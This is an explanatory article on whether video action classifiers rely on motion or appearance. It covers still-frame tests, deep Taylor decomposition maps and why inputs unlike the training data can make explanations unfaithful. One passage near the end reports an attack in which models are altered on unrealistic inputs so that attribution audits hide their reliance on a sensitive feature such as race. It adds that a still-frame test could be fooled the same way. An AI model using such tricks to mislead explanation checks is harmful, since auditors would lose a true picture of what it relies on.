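# Testing whether a video classifier relies on motion or appearance: still-frame inputs and their cost in faithfulness

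## Spatial and temporal evidence in a video classifier

A video classifier is a model that assigns a short video one label from a fixed list, usually the name of an action such as "playing violin" or "high jump". The model can reach a correct label from the content of individual frames or from the changes between them. Researchers cannot tell from the label alone which one the model relied on, so they have to test for it.

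A photograph of a person, a leash and a dog on a pavement is enough to identify the action as walking a dog, and watching the legs move adds almost nothing. Recognizing that someone is moving a cup from left to right requires the order of the frames, and playing the video backwards reverses the correct label. If a single frame shows a hand on the left side of the cup, the hand could be pushing the cup to the right or pulling it to the left.

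*Static evidence* is the information available in a single frame on its own, such as objects, scenery, clothing and body pose. *Dynamic evidence* is information available only across several frames, such as motion, order and change. The distinction follows Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, who chose "dynamic" over "motion" because a stationary flashing light changes without moving. The boundary is not entirely clear. A frame of a diver in mid-air counts as static evidence, even though anyone can infer movement from it. An animal that blends into its background in every single frame may show its outline once it moves.

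### Four datasets

Both examples have counterparts in public datasets, and four of these datasets recur in the research on motion and appearance.

UCF-101 (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 short YouTube videos of 101 human actions, such as "Walking with a dog". Many come from the same upload, so videos of the same action often share a background or performer, and the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

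Kinetics is larger and more varied. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) collected 306,245 videos of about ten seconds each, covering 400 actions, with no two videos from the same upload. To find each action in a longer upload, they ran image classifiers on its frames and cut a clip around the strongest responses. They did not expect this to narrow the data much, since each clip contains hundreds of other frames. A separate concern is that a typical Kinetics video probably has a frame near its middle that an image classifier had already matched to the action.

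For Something-Something, the labels came before the videos. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) gave crowd workers 174 templates, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and had them film themselves acting these out with objects of their own choosing. This produced 108,499 videos of two to six seconds. The same cup can appear in dozens of classes, so recognising it helps a model little. The dataset also includes near-identical actions and pretend ones, so a model has to distinguish poking something from pretending to poke it.

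The oldest and plainest of the four datasets is *Recognition of human actions*, from KTH in Stockholm. A fixed camera filmed 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping in front of uniform backgrounds, which gave 2,391 sequences of about four seconds. Because no scenery or objects identify the action, a model must rely mainly on pose and movement.

### How a model takes in time

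A *clip* is the fixed number of frames that a video model takes as one input, often 16. The simplest way to classify a clip is to run an ordinary image classifier on each frame and average the results. If $f_c(x_t)$ is the score that the classifier gives to class $c$ for frame $x_t$, the score of a clip of $T$ frames is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_c(x_t).$$

A frame-averaging model gives the same output whatever order the frames are in, so it cannot tell opening a door from closing it, as Kay and colleagues point out. Having 16 frames still helps, because a blurred frame matters less when others are sharp, but that gain comes entirely from static evidence.

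A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each position. In a *3D CNN*, the filters span time as well as height and width. The standard early example is C3D, which Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) described in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. It takes 16 colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels as a single block of numbers, and each of its filters covers a patch three pixels high, three pixels wide and three frames deep.

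One can think of such a filter as three flat slices, $w_{-}$, $w_0$ and $w_{+}$, one for each frame it covers. Leaving out a constant, its output at time $t$ is

$$z_t = w_{-}\cdot p_{t-1} + w_0\cdot p_t + w_{+}\cdot p_{t+1},$$

where $p_t$ is the patch of frame $t$ under the filter. If the three slices are equal, the filter measures what the patch looks like, averaged over three frames. If $w_0$ is zero and $w_{+}$ is the exact negative of $w_{-}$, it measures only change, and its output is zero wherever the picture stands still. Training pushes the weights towards neither extreme in particular. Most filters have a spatial and a temporal component at once, according to Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*. On an unchanging patch $p$ such a mixed filter gives $(w_{-}+w_0+w_{+})\cdot p$, which is usually some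 number other than zero, and nothing in that number marks it as the response to a motionless picture.

Later layers mix spatial and temporal information further. The network sets negative sums to zero, so a filter's output is no longer the sum of a spatial part and a temporal part, and the next layer's filters again combine three time steps. Pooling layers between the filter layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In C3D, the first pooling layer keeps all 16 time steps, and the other four each halve the number, to 8, 4, 2 and 1. By then every value draws on the whole clip. Two further layers turn these values into one score per class.

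Tran and colleagues tested whether extending a network's filters across time improved classification. On UCF-101 they compared networks whose filters covered one, three, five or seven frames. The network with one-frame filters, which process each frame separately, did clearly worst, and the one with three-frame filters did best. The networks differed by less than 0.3 per cent in their number of weights, and the one-frame version still pooled over time. The gap is therefore fair evidence that comparing neighbouring frames helps, though it does not show which actions benefit.

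The version of C3D that Kay and colleagues ran on Kinetics took 16-frame clips, each covering only 0.64 seconds. They scored a ten-second video by cutting it into clips and averaging the clip scores, which loses the order of the clips just as frame averaging loses the order of the frames. A 3D CNN used this way has dynamic evidence about a swing of the arm, but hardly any about which half of a long action came first.

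*Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) describes another design, the two-stream network, which feeds ordinary frames to one network and optical flow to another, then combines their decisions. *Optical flow* is an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two frames, so the spatial and temporal evidence at least enter the model separately. More recent models rely largely on transformers, according to *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Much of the work on still frames dates from the years of the 3D CNN, but the two kinds of evidence are also hard to separate in a transformer that combines information across frames.

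### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that an action depends on motion can be about a dataset, a model or a single decision, and each version of the claim requires different evidence.

Whether a label requires motion is a fact about the dataset, and in principle one can settle it without a model. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) showed people videos with the frames in scrambled order and asked them to choose among 5 to 15 similar actions. They looked for classes where accuracy dropped sharply compared with the intact videos. For ski jumping it dropped by 73 percentage points, because annotators confused it with other kinds of skiing. They selected 50 of the 574 classes in Kinetics and Something-Something combined. That number depends on the threshold (40 points for Kinetics, 60 for Something-Something), but even in Something-Something, annotators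 could still recognize many classes from the scrambled videos.

They had good reason not to use a model as the judge. A model may fail on scrambled video because the class is hard, and it may succeed because it was already poor at using time. Comparisons between models still give a hint of how much time matters in each dataset. On Kinetics, Kay and colleagues measured 56.0 per cent accuracy for a network that averaged over separate frames and 56.1 for a 3D CNN. On a 40-class selection from Something-Something, Goyal and colleagues measured 12 per cent for frame averaging and about 30 for a 3D CNN, with both networks trained from scratch. The networks also differed in other ways, so neither comparison isolates their handling of time, but the gap was much larger on Something-Something.

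Whether a label requires motion also depends on the other labels in the list. A single frame is enough to identify dog walking if no other class involves a person, a leash and a dog. If the list also included "standing with a dog", the same frame might not be enough to distinguish the two.

Whether a model uses motion is a fact about that trained model, and the dataset alone does not settle it. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) set out to measure it in *What Makes a Video a Video*. A model can fail to pick up motion that the labels require, and it will then score badly. For example, the 3D CNN of Goyal and colleagues mislabelled 88.5 per cent of the videos when it had to choose among all 174 templates. A model can also use motion that the labels do not require, such as the bobbing of a camera held by someone walking behind a dog. Goyal and colleagues list camera shake, overall speed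 and hand position among the indirect cues by which a network can "cheat". Camera shake is dynamic evidence, so a model that relies on it does use motion, though not in the intended sense.

Training data strongly affect which evidence a video classifier uses. Wang and colleagues show the same video of someone cutting food to copies of one transformer, MotionFormer, trained on different datasets. The highlighted regions are the ginger, garlic and coriander lying around in the copy trained on a later version of Kinetics, but they follow the path of the knife in the copy trained on Something-Something. This is a single illustration, and a highlighted region is itself an explanation that may be wrong, but the difference fits what one would expect from the two datasets.

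An *attribution map*, also called a relevance or saliency map, is the usual tool for finding which parts of a clip counted towards a particular decision because they moved. It gives each pixel or frame a number for its contribution to a class score. Suppose the map for a dog-walking clip has high values on the dog's legs. The legs may have counted because of their shape or because of how they swing. The map has only one number per pixel per frame, so it cannot distinguish the two. This limitation led Hiley and colleagues to try subtracting the map of a motionless version of the clip.

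An explanation of whether a video classifier relies on motion or appearance is useful only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. This matters for maps meant to show motion, because a patch of colour on a moving limb looks right to almost everyone, whatever the network computed. They also argue that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

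### The still-frame test

The most direct way to test whether a video classifier relies on motion is to remove the motion. The simplest version of this test repeats one frame of a clip until it fills the model's normal input length, which is 16 frames for C3D. It then compares the model's class score on this *still clip* with its score on the original.

Hiley and colleagues repeat the frame because C3D and similar networks accept only inputs of a fixed size. They use copies rather than black frames to avoid creating false temporal information, since the jump from picture to black would itself be an abrupt change.

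The test is exact for a frame-averaging model, because the average of 16 identical scores is the score of that frame, and the image classifier inside handles it like any other frame. The test is not guaranteed to be exact for a 3D CNN. Its filters were trained on clips that change from frame to frame, so a block of 16 identical frames may be an *off-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those in the training data, so that training did not determine how the model responds to it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's output on such inputs can depend heavily on accidents like the random starting values of its weights, which are not what readers of an explanation want to learn about.

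Huang and colleagues raise this worry about still clips in particular, and add that keeping a single frame also discards the static evidence in the other fifteen. One of those may have been the frame that showed the dog. If the score for "walking the dog" stays high on a still clip, the frame that was kept was evidently enough for the model. If the score falls, the cause could be the missing motion, the discarded frames or the strangeness of the input, and we can't tell from the size of the fall how much each contributed.

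## Explaining a clip with copies of one frame and subtracting the result

At a workshop on explainable AI in August 2019, Hiley and colleagues presented a method for separating motion from appearance in an attribution map. They make a map for the full clip. For each frame, they also make a map for a still clip that repeats that frame, and subtract it from the original map. They treat the remainder as the contribution of motion.

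### How deep Taylor decomposition assigns relevance

The maps come from *deep Taylor decomposition*, which belongs to a family of methods called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the family for images. The procedure takes the score of one class and works backwards through the network. Each neuron has a certain amount of *relevance* and divides it among the neurons that feed into it, layer by layer, until all of it has arrived at the pixels. The total stays the same throughout:

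$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\sum_i R_i=\dots=\sum_{t}\sum_{p} R_{p,t}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score for clip $x$, $R_j$ and $R_i$ are the relevances of neurons in two adjacent layers (with $i$ in the layer nearer the pixels), and $R_{p,t}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ in frame $t$. A positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

Keeping the total constant still allows many ways to distribute the score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the total would be right even if the method spread the score evenly over all the pixels or gave all of it to the first pixel. So the method also needs a rule for how each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues divides it in proportion to what each input contributed,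 so an input that supplied a third of a neuron's weighted sum gets a third of that neuron's relevance.

Montavon and colleagues derived their own rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near some point from its value and slope there. The point they use is a *root point*, an input that resembles the real one but has a score of zero. Their cartoon example is a photograph of a building in which the building is blurred and the trees and sky are left alone. A pixel's relevance is then the difference between its real value and its value at the root point, multiplied by how strongly the score responds to that pixel. Searching for a good root point for an entire network is slow and may fail, so they apply the expansion to one neuron at a time, which is why they call the method "deep". For the inner layers this gives the main rule:

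$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\, w_{i'j}^{+}}\;R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ if that weight is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has 10 units of relevance and three inputs, which added 6, added 2 and subtracted 3. The first input gets 7.5 units, the second gets 2.5 and the third gets nothing.

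The other layers have simpler rules. Relevance passes unchanged through the steps that set negative sums to zero. In a pooling layer that keeps the largest value, all the relevance goes to that value. At the pixels, the rule adds terms for the lowest and highest possible pixel values, which keeps the result from going negative.

Hiley and colleagues implemented a variant in which inputs that lowered a neuron's sum also get a share of its relevance, with a minus sign. Two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the weights of the positive and negative shares. The main rule is the special case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) notes. The 2019 workshop paper doesn't give values for the constants. If $\beta$ was above zero, the maps could contain negative numbers even before the subtraction.

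### One still clip for each frame

Let $x^{(t)}$ be the still clip made of copies of frame $t$. The motion map for that frame is

$$M_t = R_t(x) - R_s\!\left(x^{(t)}\right),$$

where $R_t(x)$ is the slice of the full clip's map that belongs to frame $t$, and $R_s(x^{(t)})$ is the slice at position $s$ of the still clip's map. A 16-frame clip needs 16 still clips, so the whole procedure takes 17 runs forward through the network and 17 back.

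Surrounding a single picture with black frames would add false motion, and any filter that measures only change would respond to it. Such a filter gives zero throughout a still clip, but with the black frames it gives $w_{+}\cdot p$ just before the picture and $w_{-}\cdot p$ just after it. Hiley and colleagues also considered changing the network's pooling so that it could accept a single frame, but decided against it because the frame would then keep more spatial detail than it does as part of a clip.

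Copying frames is still the usual choice. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) search for the frames a video classifier needs and replace each discarded frame with a copy of the nearest one they kept. They reject black and average frames because these move the input away from the training data. That is a reason to prefer copies to black frames, but it doesn't show that a clip made entirely of copies is close to the training data.

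The method explains every still clip with respect to the class that the model predicted for the full clip. If the model labels a pull-ups clip correctly but labels one of its still clips "golf swing", the method maps the pixels of that still clip that support "pull-ups". Subtracting a golf-swing map from a pull-ups map would mix evidence for two different classes.

It is less clear how much this precaution achieves. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ to explain one photograph twice, once for "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". The two maps were almost identical. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices sends nearly every input in the same direction, so the choice of class changes the strength of the map much more than its pattern.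 They found the same tendency with the common setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$. They tested image networks, and a 3D CNN may behave somewhat differently. If it behaves the same way, choosing another class would mostly change how much the method subtracts everywhere.

The workshop paper also does not specify $s$, the slice of the still clip's map to subtract. It describes subtracting "the spatial-only deep Taylor explanation for each frame" from the clip's explanation, but a still clip has 16 frames, so its map has 16 slices. The obvious candidates are the slice in the frame's original position and the average of all 16.

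This matters because results for C3D suggest that the 16 slices are unequal, even though the frames are identical. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) applied deep Taylor decomposition to a C3D network trained on Sports-1M, a collection of about a million sports videos. They added up the relevance in each frame for 1,000 test videos and found that it was concentrated at the two ends of the clip. In the curve they fitted to the averages, the end frames have roughly twice as much relevance as the middle ones. An untrained copy of the network had slightly less relevance at the ends, so the pattern comes from training. They then varied the spacing between frames, starting with a single frame repeated 16 times, and the concentration at the ends was strong when the frames were identical or close together. The slice from position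 1 of a still clip will therefore tend to have much more relevance than the slice from position 8, though both show the same picture.

### Two clips from UCF-101

Hiley and colleagues took a C3D network with publicly available weights and trained it further on UCF-101, reaching 75 per cent validation accuracy. They illustrated the method on two 16-frame clips.

The paper shows frames 1, 6, 10 and 16 of a clip of a man doing pull-ups. In the ordinary map, most of the scene is relevant, especially its edges, and the still-clip maps highlight edges even more heavily. After subtraction, much positive relevance remains on the man's head and the core of his body, while the background, the metal frame and the watermark turn negative. Most of the remaining relevance is at the top and bottom of the pull-up, with hardly any in between. Hiley and colleagues think this may reflect the sharp change of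 direction at those points.

The other example shows frames 1 to 4 of a clip of a tennis serve. In the ordinary map, the ball and the player's upper body hardly stand out from the lawn and the building behind them. After subtraction, the ball and upper body stand out by about the same amount in all four frames.

These pictures are plausible, but they may not be faithful. In the pull-ups clip, the top and bottom of the movement may have mattered because the man changed direction there, or only because they fell at the ends of the clip. In the ordinary map, frames 1 and 16 have far more relevance than the two frames between them, and Anders and colleagues found relevance concentrated at those same positions in C3D for videos of all kinds. If the subtraction used an average slice, it would leave most of that concentration in place. Cutting the clip to start half a pull-up later would help to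 tell the two explanations apart, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

Edges are prominent in both sets of maps, which fits a known weakness of the method. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that rules that discard negative contributions make a map look more like the input. They prove that with random weights and one large hidden layer, the map is approximately the input. Two maps that both resemble frame $t$ will largely cancel when subtracted, and what remains depends a good deal on their relative strength. A simple check would be to replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the motion map still picks out the man. Hiley and colleagues report neither this check nor a measurement across the dataset, though they say other test clips gave similar results.

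The network classified the full pull-ups clip correctly but got all four still clips made from its frames wrong, a result that doesn't depend on any map. It labeled the still clips from frames 1, 6, 10 and 16 as wall push-ups, golf swing, clean and jerk, and clean and jerk, respectively. "Golf swing" is an odd label for a man hanging from a bar, which hints that the network may have trouble with still clips beyond the missing motion.

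In a survey from the same year, Hiley and colleagues say the result shows that models "do seem to attribute relevance to some objects" because of their motion, much more than their appearance. But two illustrated clips are weak evidence for a claim about models in general.

### Why the authors call it an approximation

The workshop paper itself describes the method more cautiously, as only an approximation of a true separation, and gives two reasons. The first is that the spatial and temporal relevance do not add up to the original relevance, so they cannot be true fractions of it. Taken literally, this is puzzling, because the temporal map is the original minus the spatial map. The two must add up to the original unless there is a further step, such as rescaling or dropping negative values, and the paper describes none. A more charitable reading is that the spatial map exceeds the original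 in places, so it cannot be a fraction of the original there.

The second reason concerns the pull-ups class. When the network labelled still clips "clean and jerk", their maps for "pull-ups" showed more relevance than the map for the same frames in the full clip, which the network labelled "pull-ups". This can happen because the label depends on which class scores highest, and the score for pull-ups can rise while the score for clean and jerk rises further. But the increase makes the subtraction hard to interpret. If removing the motion increases the relevance for pull-ups, then by the method's arithmetic the motion counted against pull-ups.

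Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), including several of the same researchers, are more critical in a follow-up paper, *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. They argue that the negative values in the temporal maps show that the method does not decompose relevance accurately, and that it can only point to regions where motion possibly matters. They also object that the explanations are unfaithful because the network has never seen still clips, and that the computation grows with the number of frames. They propose a replacement, selective relevance, which needs no still clips.

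The objection about negative values is a good one. The watermark never moves, so a correct motion map should give it about zero, but subtraction can make its value negative because relevance is divided in proportion to each input's contribution. Suppose a neuron has 10 units of relevance to pass on in both the full clip and the still clip. In the full clip, the man's body contributes 6 and the watermark 4, so the watermark gets 4 units. In the still clip, the body's contribution falls to 1 while the watermark's stays at 4, so the watermark gets four fifths of the relevance, or 8 units. Subtracting the still-clip result from the full-clip result gives the watermark −4, even though its contribution was the same in both clips.

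How much the objection about computing time matters depends on the attribution method. In the 2020 timings, one deep Taylor map took about 1.2 milliseconds, so 17 would take about 20 milliseconds. That is well under the roughly half a second that 16 frames last at normal speed, which Hiley and colleagues use as a loose limit for live video. Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps, took 136 milliseconds per map, so 17 would take 2.3 seconds. Models that take many more frames would need more time, since they require more still clips and each run is also slower.

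### A clip of two frames

Some of the trouble with subtraction would remain even if the network handled still clips perfectly. A model small enough to work out by hand shows this. Let a clip have two frames, each reduced to a single number, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Appearance contributes $x_1+x_2$ to the score and motion contributes $2(x_2-x_1)$:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2)+2(x_2-x_1).$$

With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, appearance contributes 3 and motion contributes 2, so the score is 5. The still clip made from the first frame, $(1,1)$, scores 2, and the one made from the second, $(2,2)$, scores 4. Subtracting these scores gives motion a contribution of $5-2=3$ or $5-4=1$. Neither is the true value of 2, because replacing a frame also changes the clip's appearance. Subtracting the average of the two still-clip scores gives the correct value, $5-3=2$.

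So it is sensible to make a still clip from every frame, as Hiley and colleagues do. But their method subtracts maps, and there the choice of slice comes back. Collecting terms, the score is $3x_2-x_1$. The first frame has a negative weight, so the main deep Taylor rule gives all the relevance to the second position:

| Input | Score | Relevance at position 1 | Relevance at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
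| Full clip (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Still clip of frame 1 (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Still clip of frame 2 (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Subtracting the slice in the frame's own position gives $0-0=0$ for the first frame and $5-4=1$ for the second, so motion gets 1 in total. Subtracting the average of each still clip's two slices gives $0-1=-1$ for the first frame and $5-2=3$ for the second, for a total of 2. The second total is correct, but the first frame gets a negative value even though nothing in it counts against the motion.

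The plain proportional rule of Bach and colleagues assigns −1 and 6 to the two frames of the full clip. The own-position slices of the two still clips are also −1 and 6, so the motion map is zero everywhere, although motion contributed 2. In a model that only adds up weighted pixels, a frame's relevance is its own value times a fixed weight, and replacing the other frame with a copy doesn't change it.

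Even with averaging, the subtraction can attribute the effect of a frame's position to motion. Suppose a model weights the second frame three times as heavily as the first, with score $x_1+3x_2$. It scores 7 on the clip $(1,2)$ and 4 and 8 on the still clips, which average 6. The remaining 1 is counted as motion, though it comes only from the heavier weight on the second frame. C3D's extra relevance at the ends of a clip suggests that real networks also weight frames differently by position.

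### When appearance and motion count together

In the examples so far, the score is the sum of separate contributions from appearance and motion. In real networks, part of the score can also depend on the two together. For example, moving up and down is good evidence for pull-ups if there is a bar overhead, but weak evidence otherwise.

To see what subtraction does with that part, keep appearance at $a=3$ and motion at $m=2$, and add their product:

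$$f = a+m+am = 3+2+6 = 11.$$

Removing the motion lowers the score from 11 to 3, so motion appears to contribute 8. Starting from nothing and adding only the motion gives 2, so motion appears to contribute 2. Both calculations are correct. They differ by the 6 that neither motion nor appearance produces alone, and subtraction includes all of that 6 in the contribution of whichever factor is removed. Removing appearance instead would make its contribution appear to be 9, and the apparent contributions of 8 and 9 would add up to more than the full score of 11.

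Averaging over still clips doesn't help here. The two still clips from before have appearance 2 and 4 and no motion, so they score 2 and 4, and the average loss is again 8.

Deep Taylor decomposition has no separate place for a joint contribution either. Montavon and colleagues keep only the first-order terms of the Taylor expansion, because most higher-order terms involve several pixels at once and are harder to divide among them. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* shows that deep Taylor decomposition still assigns portions of the joint effects to single variables. The map of the full clip therefore already contains some mixture of bar and movement at each pixel before the subtraction. The theory gives little guidance on whether that mixture is right. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that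 if the root points may depend on the input to each layer, one can choose them to justify any map.

The joint part can also be negative when two cues are interchangeable. Suppose a model's score is the larger of $a$ and $m$. With $a=3$ and $m=2$, the score is 3, and removing the motion leaves it at 3. Subtraction then assigns motion a contribution of 0, though motion alone would have scored 2. If a network can recognize dog walking from either the leash or the gait, this test would make it look as if the network didn't use the gait.

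One way to treat the factors evenly is to remove them in both orders and average, as Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, does for moving 3D point clouds. For each part of the body, Wang's method needs four scores: $f_{11}$ for the original, $f_{10}$ with the motion frozen, $f_{01}$ with the shape replaced by a featureless blob that follows the same path, and $f_{00}$ with the blob held still. Motion's share is

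$$S_{\text{motion}}=\tfrac12\big[(f_{11}-f_{10})+(f_{01}-f_{00})\big].$$

In the product example this is $\tfrac12[(11-3)+(2-0)]=5$, and the matching formula for appearance gives 6, so the shares add up to 11. The joint part is $f_{11}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{00}=6$. The one-order answers for motion differ from the even split by half of the joint part, with 8 being 3 above it and 2 being 3 below. The even split, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is a convention. Nothing in the model makes half of the joint part belong to motion, which is a good reason to report the 6 separately, as Wang does.

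The still-frame method uses only two of these four scores, $f_{11}$ and $f_{10}$. It gives 8 for motion whether the model computes $a+m+am$ or adds an appearance of 3 and a motion of 8. Telling those models apart would require an input that keeps a clip's motion and removes its appearance. A moving blob can serve as that input for a point cloud, but in ordinary video anything that visibly moves also has an appearance.

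## Why an unfamiliar input can make an explanation unfaithful

Even if the arithmetic is correct, a still-frame test depends on how the network responds to a clip in which nothing moves. Hiley and colleagues objected in 2020 that the network has never seen such clips. They concluded that the explanations "cannot be trusted", but they spent only two sentences on the point and did not measure it. Their experiments compared ordinary attribution maps with filtered ones, and none used a still clip.

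The faithfulness of an explanation that uses a still clip depends on whether training did anything to determine the classifier's response to such a clip. Showing that the clip is new to the classifier is not enough, because every test video is new and a good classifier labels most of them correctly.

### Two models that agree on every training clip

The two-frame model from the last section, in which appearance contributes $x_1+x_2$ and motion contributes $2(x_2-x_1)$, is enough to show the problem. Call it model A. Let model B equal A, except that B scores 3 lower when the frames are nearly the same:

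$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}A(x_1,x_2) & \text{if } |x_2-x_1|\ge 0.5,\\ A(x_1,x_2)-3 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the two frames differ by at least 0.5 in every training clip. A and B then give identical scores on all the training data and on any test data of the same kind, so their accuracy is the same and the data gives no reason to prefer either.

Both models score 5 on the clip $(1,2)$. For A, subtracting the average of the two still-clip scores gives motion a share of 2, as before. B scores −1 and 1 on the still clips, which average 0, so the test gives motion all 5. The size of the gap is also arbitrary. With a penalty of 10, the test would give motion 12, and with a bonus of 2, it would give motion 0. Neither change would affect the scores on the training clips.

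B's formula does use motion more than A's, since it adds 3 points for any clip that moves. But every training clip gets those 3 points, so they are a constant on that data and don't help distinguish one training clip from another.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) makes the same argument about attribution methods that run a model on altered inputs. A model can match the truth on all the data and still get very different attributions, because it differs from the truth on inputs outside the data. The paper also describes an attack that exploits this. The attackers took models whose decisions on real data depended only on a sensitive feature, such as race, and changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs until the attributions gave that feature no weight. A still-frame test would be even easier to fool, since a few lines of code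 can check whether all the frames are identical.

### Where the response to an unfamiliar input comes from

Without an attacker, a network is unlikely to contain a clean 3-point penalty, but its training data can still affect how it responds to a still clip. Hase and colleagues name two other sources of that response, the *model prior* and the random seed. The model prior is the set of tendencies that a model's design and settings give it before it learns anything. The random seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

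Their example comes from text. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a symbol for a missing word. Every measurement depends on the model's score for that symbol. The symbol never occurred in the training data, so its score came largely from the prior and the random seed, not from the data.

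Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. For example, someone reading a motion map expects it to show what the network learned about movement, but part of the map may instead reflect the network's random initial weights.

To see how much the removal method matters, they trained ten copies of two language models on each of two text datasets and deleted random words in five ways. The deleted words were the same each time, so differences in accuracy had to come from what replaced them. In one comparison, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the missing-word symbol.

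They then added versions of the training texts with many words missing, so that gaps would no longer be unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The equivalent for video is to train on still clips.

The explanations changed as well. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal lowered a model's confidence most. On one dataset, removing the words found by random search lowered confidence by about 56 points in ordinary models and about 32 in models trained with gaps. Much of the words' apparent importance disappeared once gaps were familiar. The comparison is imperfect because models trained with gaps may also have learned to rely on different words.

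### Retraining, and why it changes the question

An earlier remedy goes further and trains a new model for every alteration. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps find the pixels that matter. The usual test deletes the pixels with the highest attribution values and measures the fall in accuracy. They objected that accuracy could fall because the deleted pixels held useful information or because the altered pictures are unlike those the model was trained on. So they deleted the pixels from the training pictures too, trained new networks from scratch and tested those. They called this *remove and retrain*.

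An image classifier that was right 76.68 per cent of the time on intact photographs fell to 0.5 per cent when a flat colour replaced a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels. Networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and missing information could not explain the original classifier's drop in accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues also give an artificial example, which I think shows something different from what they intended.

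In one experiment, researchers generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and deleted the twelve uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be deleted. They count the early fall as an error of the test without retraining.

But their formula adds the same random noise, at different strengths, to all 16 features. A model fitted to this data uses the twelve uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four, so the early fall correctly reflected the original model's dependence on those twelve. A retrained model doesn't need them, because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. Retraining therefore correctly showed that the twelve features are uninformative, but wrongly suggested that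 the original model didn't use them.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attribution map. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes from this that the method reveals more about the key features of a dataset than about a particular model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network may also learn cues that the old one never had, such as the positions of the missing pixels.

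A better result in a remove-and-retrain test does not always mean a better attribution map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring the maps improved their results in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add any information about the network. Blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together, and losing a solid patch lowers a network's accuracy more than losing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, deleting half of the pixels at random left 71 per cent accuracy after retraining, while deleting a random rectangle of the same area left 28 per cent.

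Retraining a video classifier on still clips would measure how well static evidence alone can identify the actions. This is useful to know about a dataset, but it would not show what the original classifier relied on. Even if the retrained network recognised dog walking from the leash as well as the original did from the full clip, the original could still have relied on the gait.

### The case for taking the response at face value

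Hase and colleagues concede that if a single trained model's confidence falls when someone replaces part of the input, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall. Including the altered input in the training data would have produced a different model.

A network has a definite output for every block of numbers of the right size, so model B's score of −1 on the still clip $(1,1)$ is as much a fact about B as its score of 5 on $(1,2)$. On this view, an explanation that ignored the still clip would leave out part of what B computes. Choosing 2 over 5 as the answer for B because it looks more sensible would also mean judging plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep out of any measure of faithfulness.

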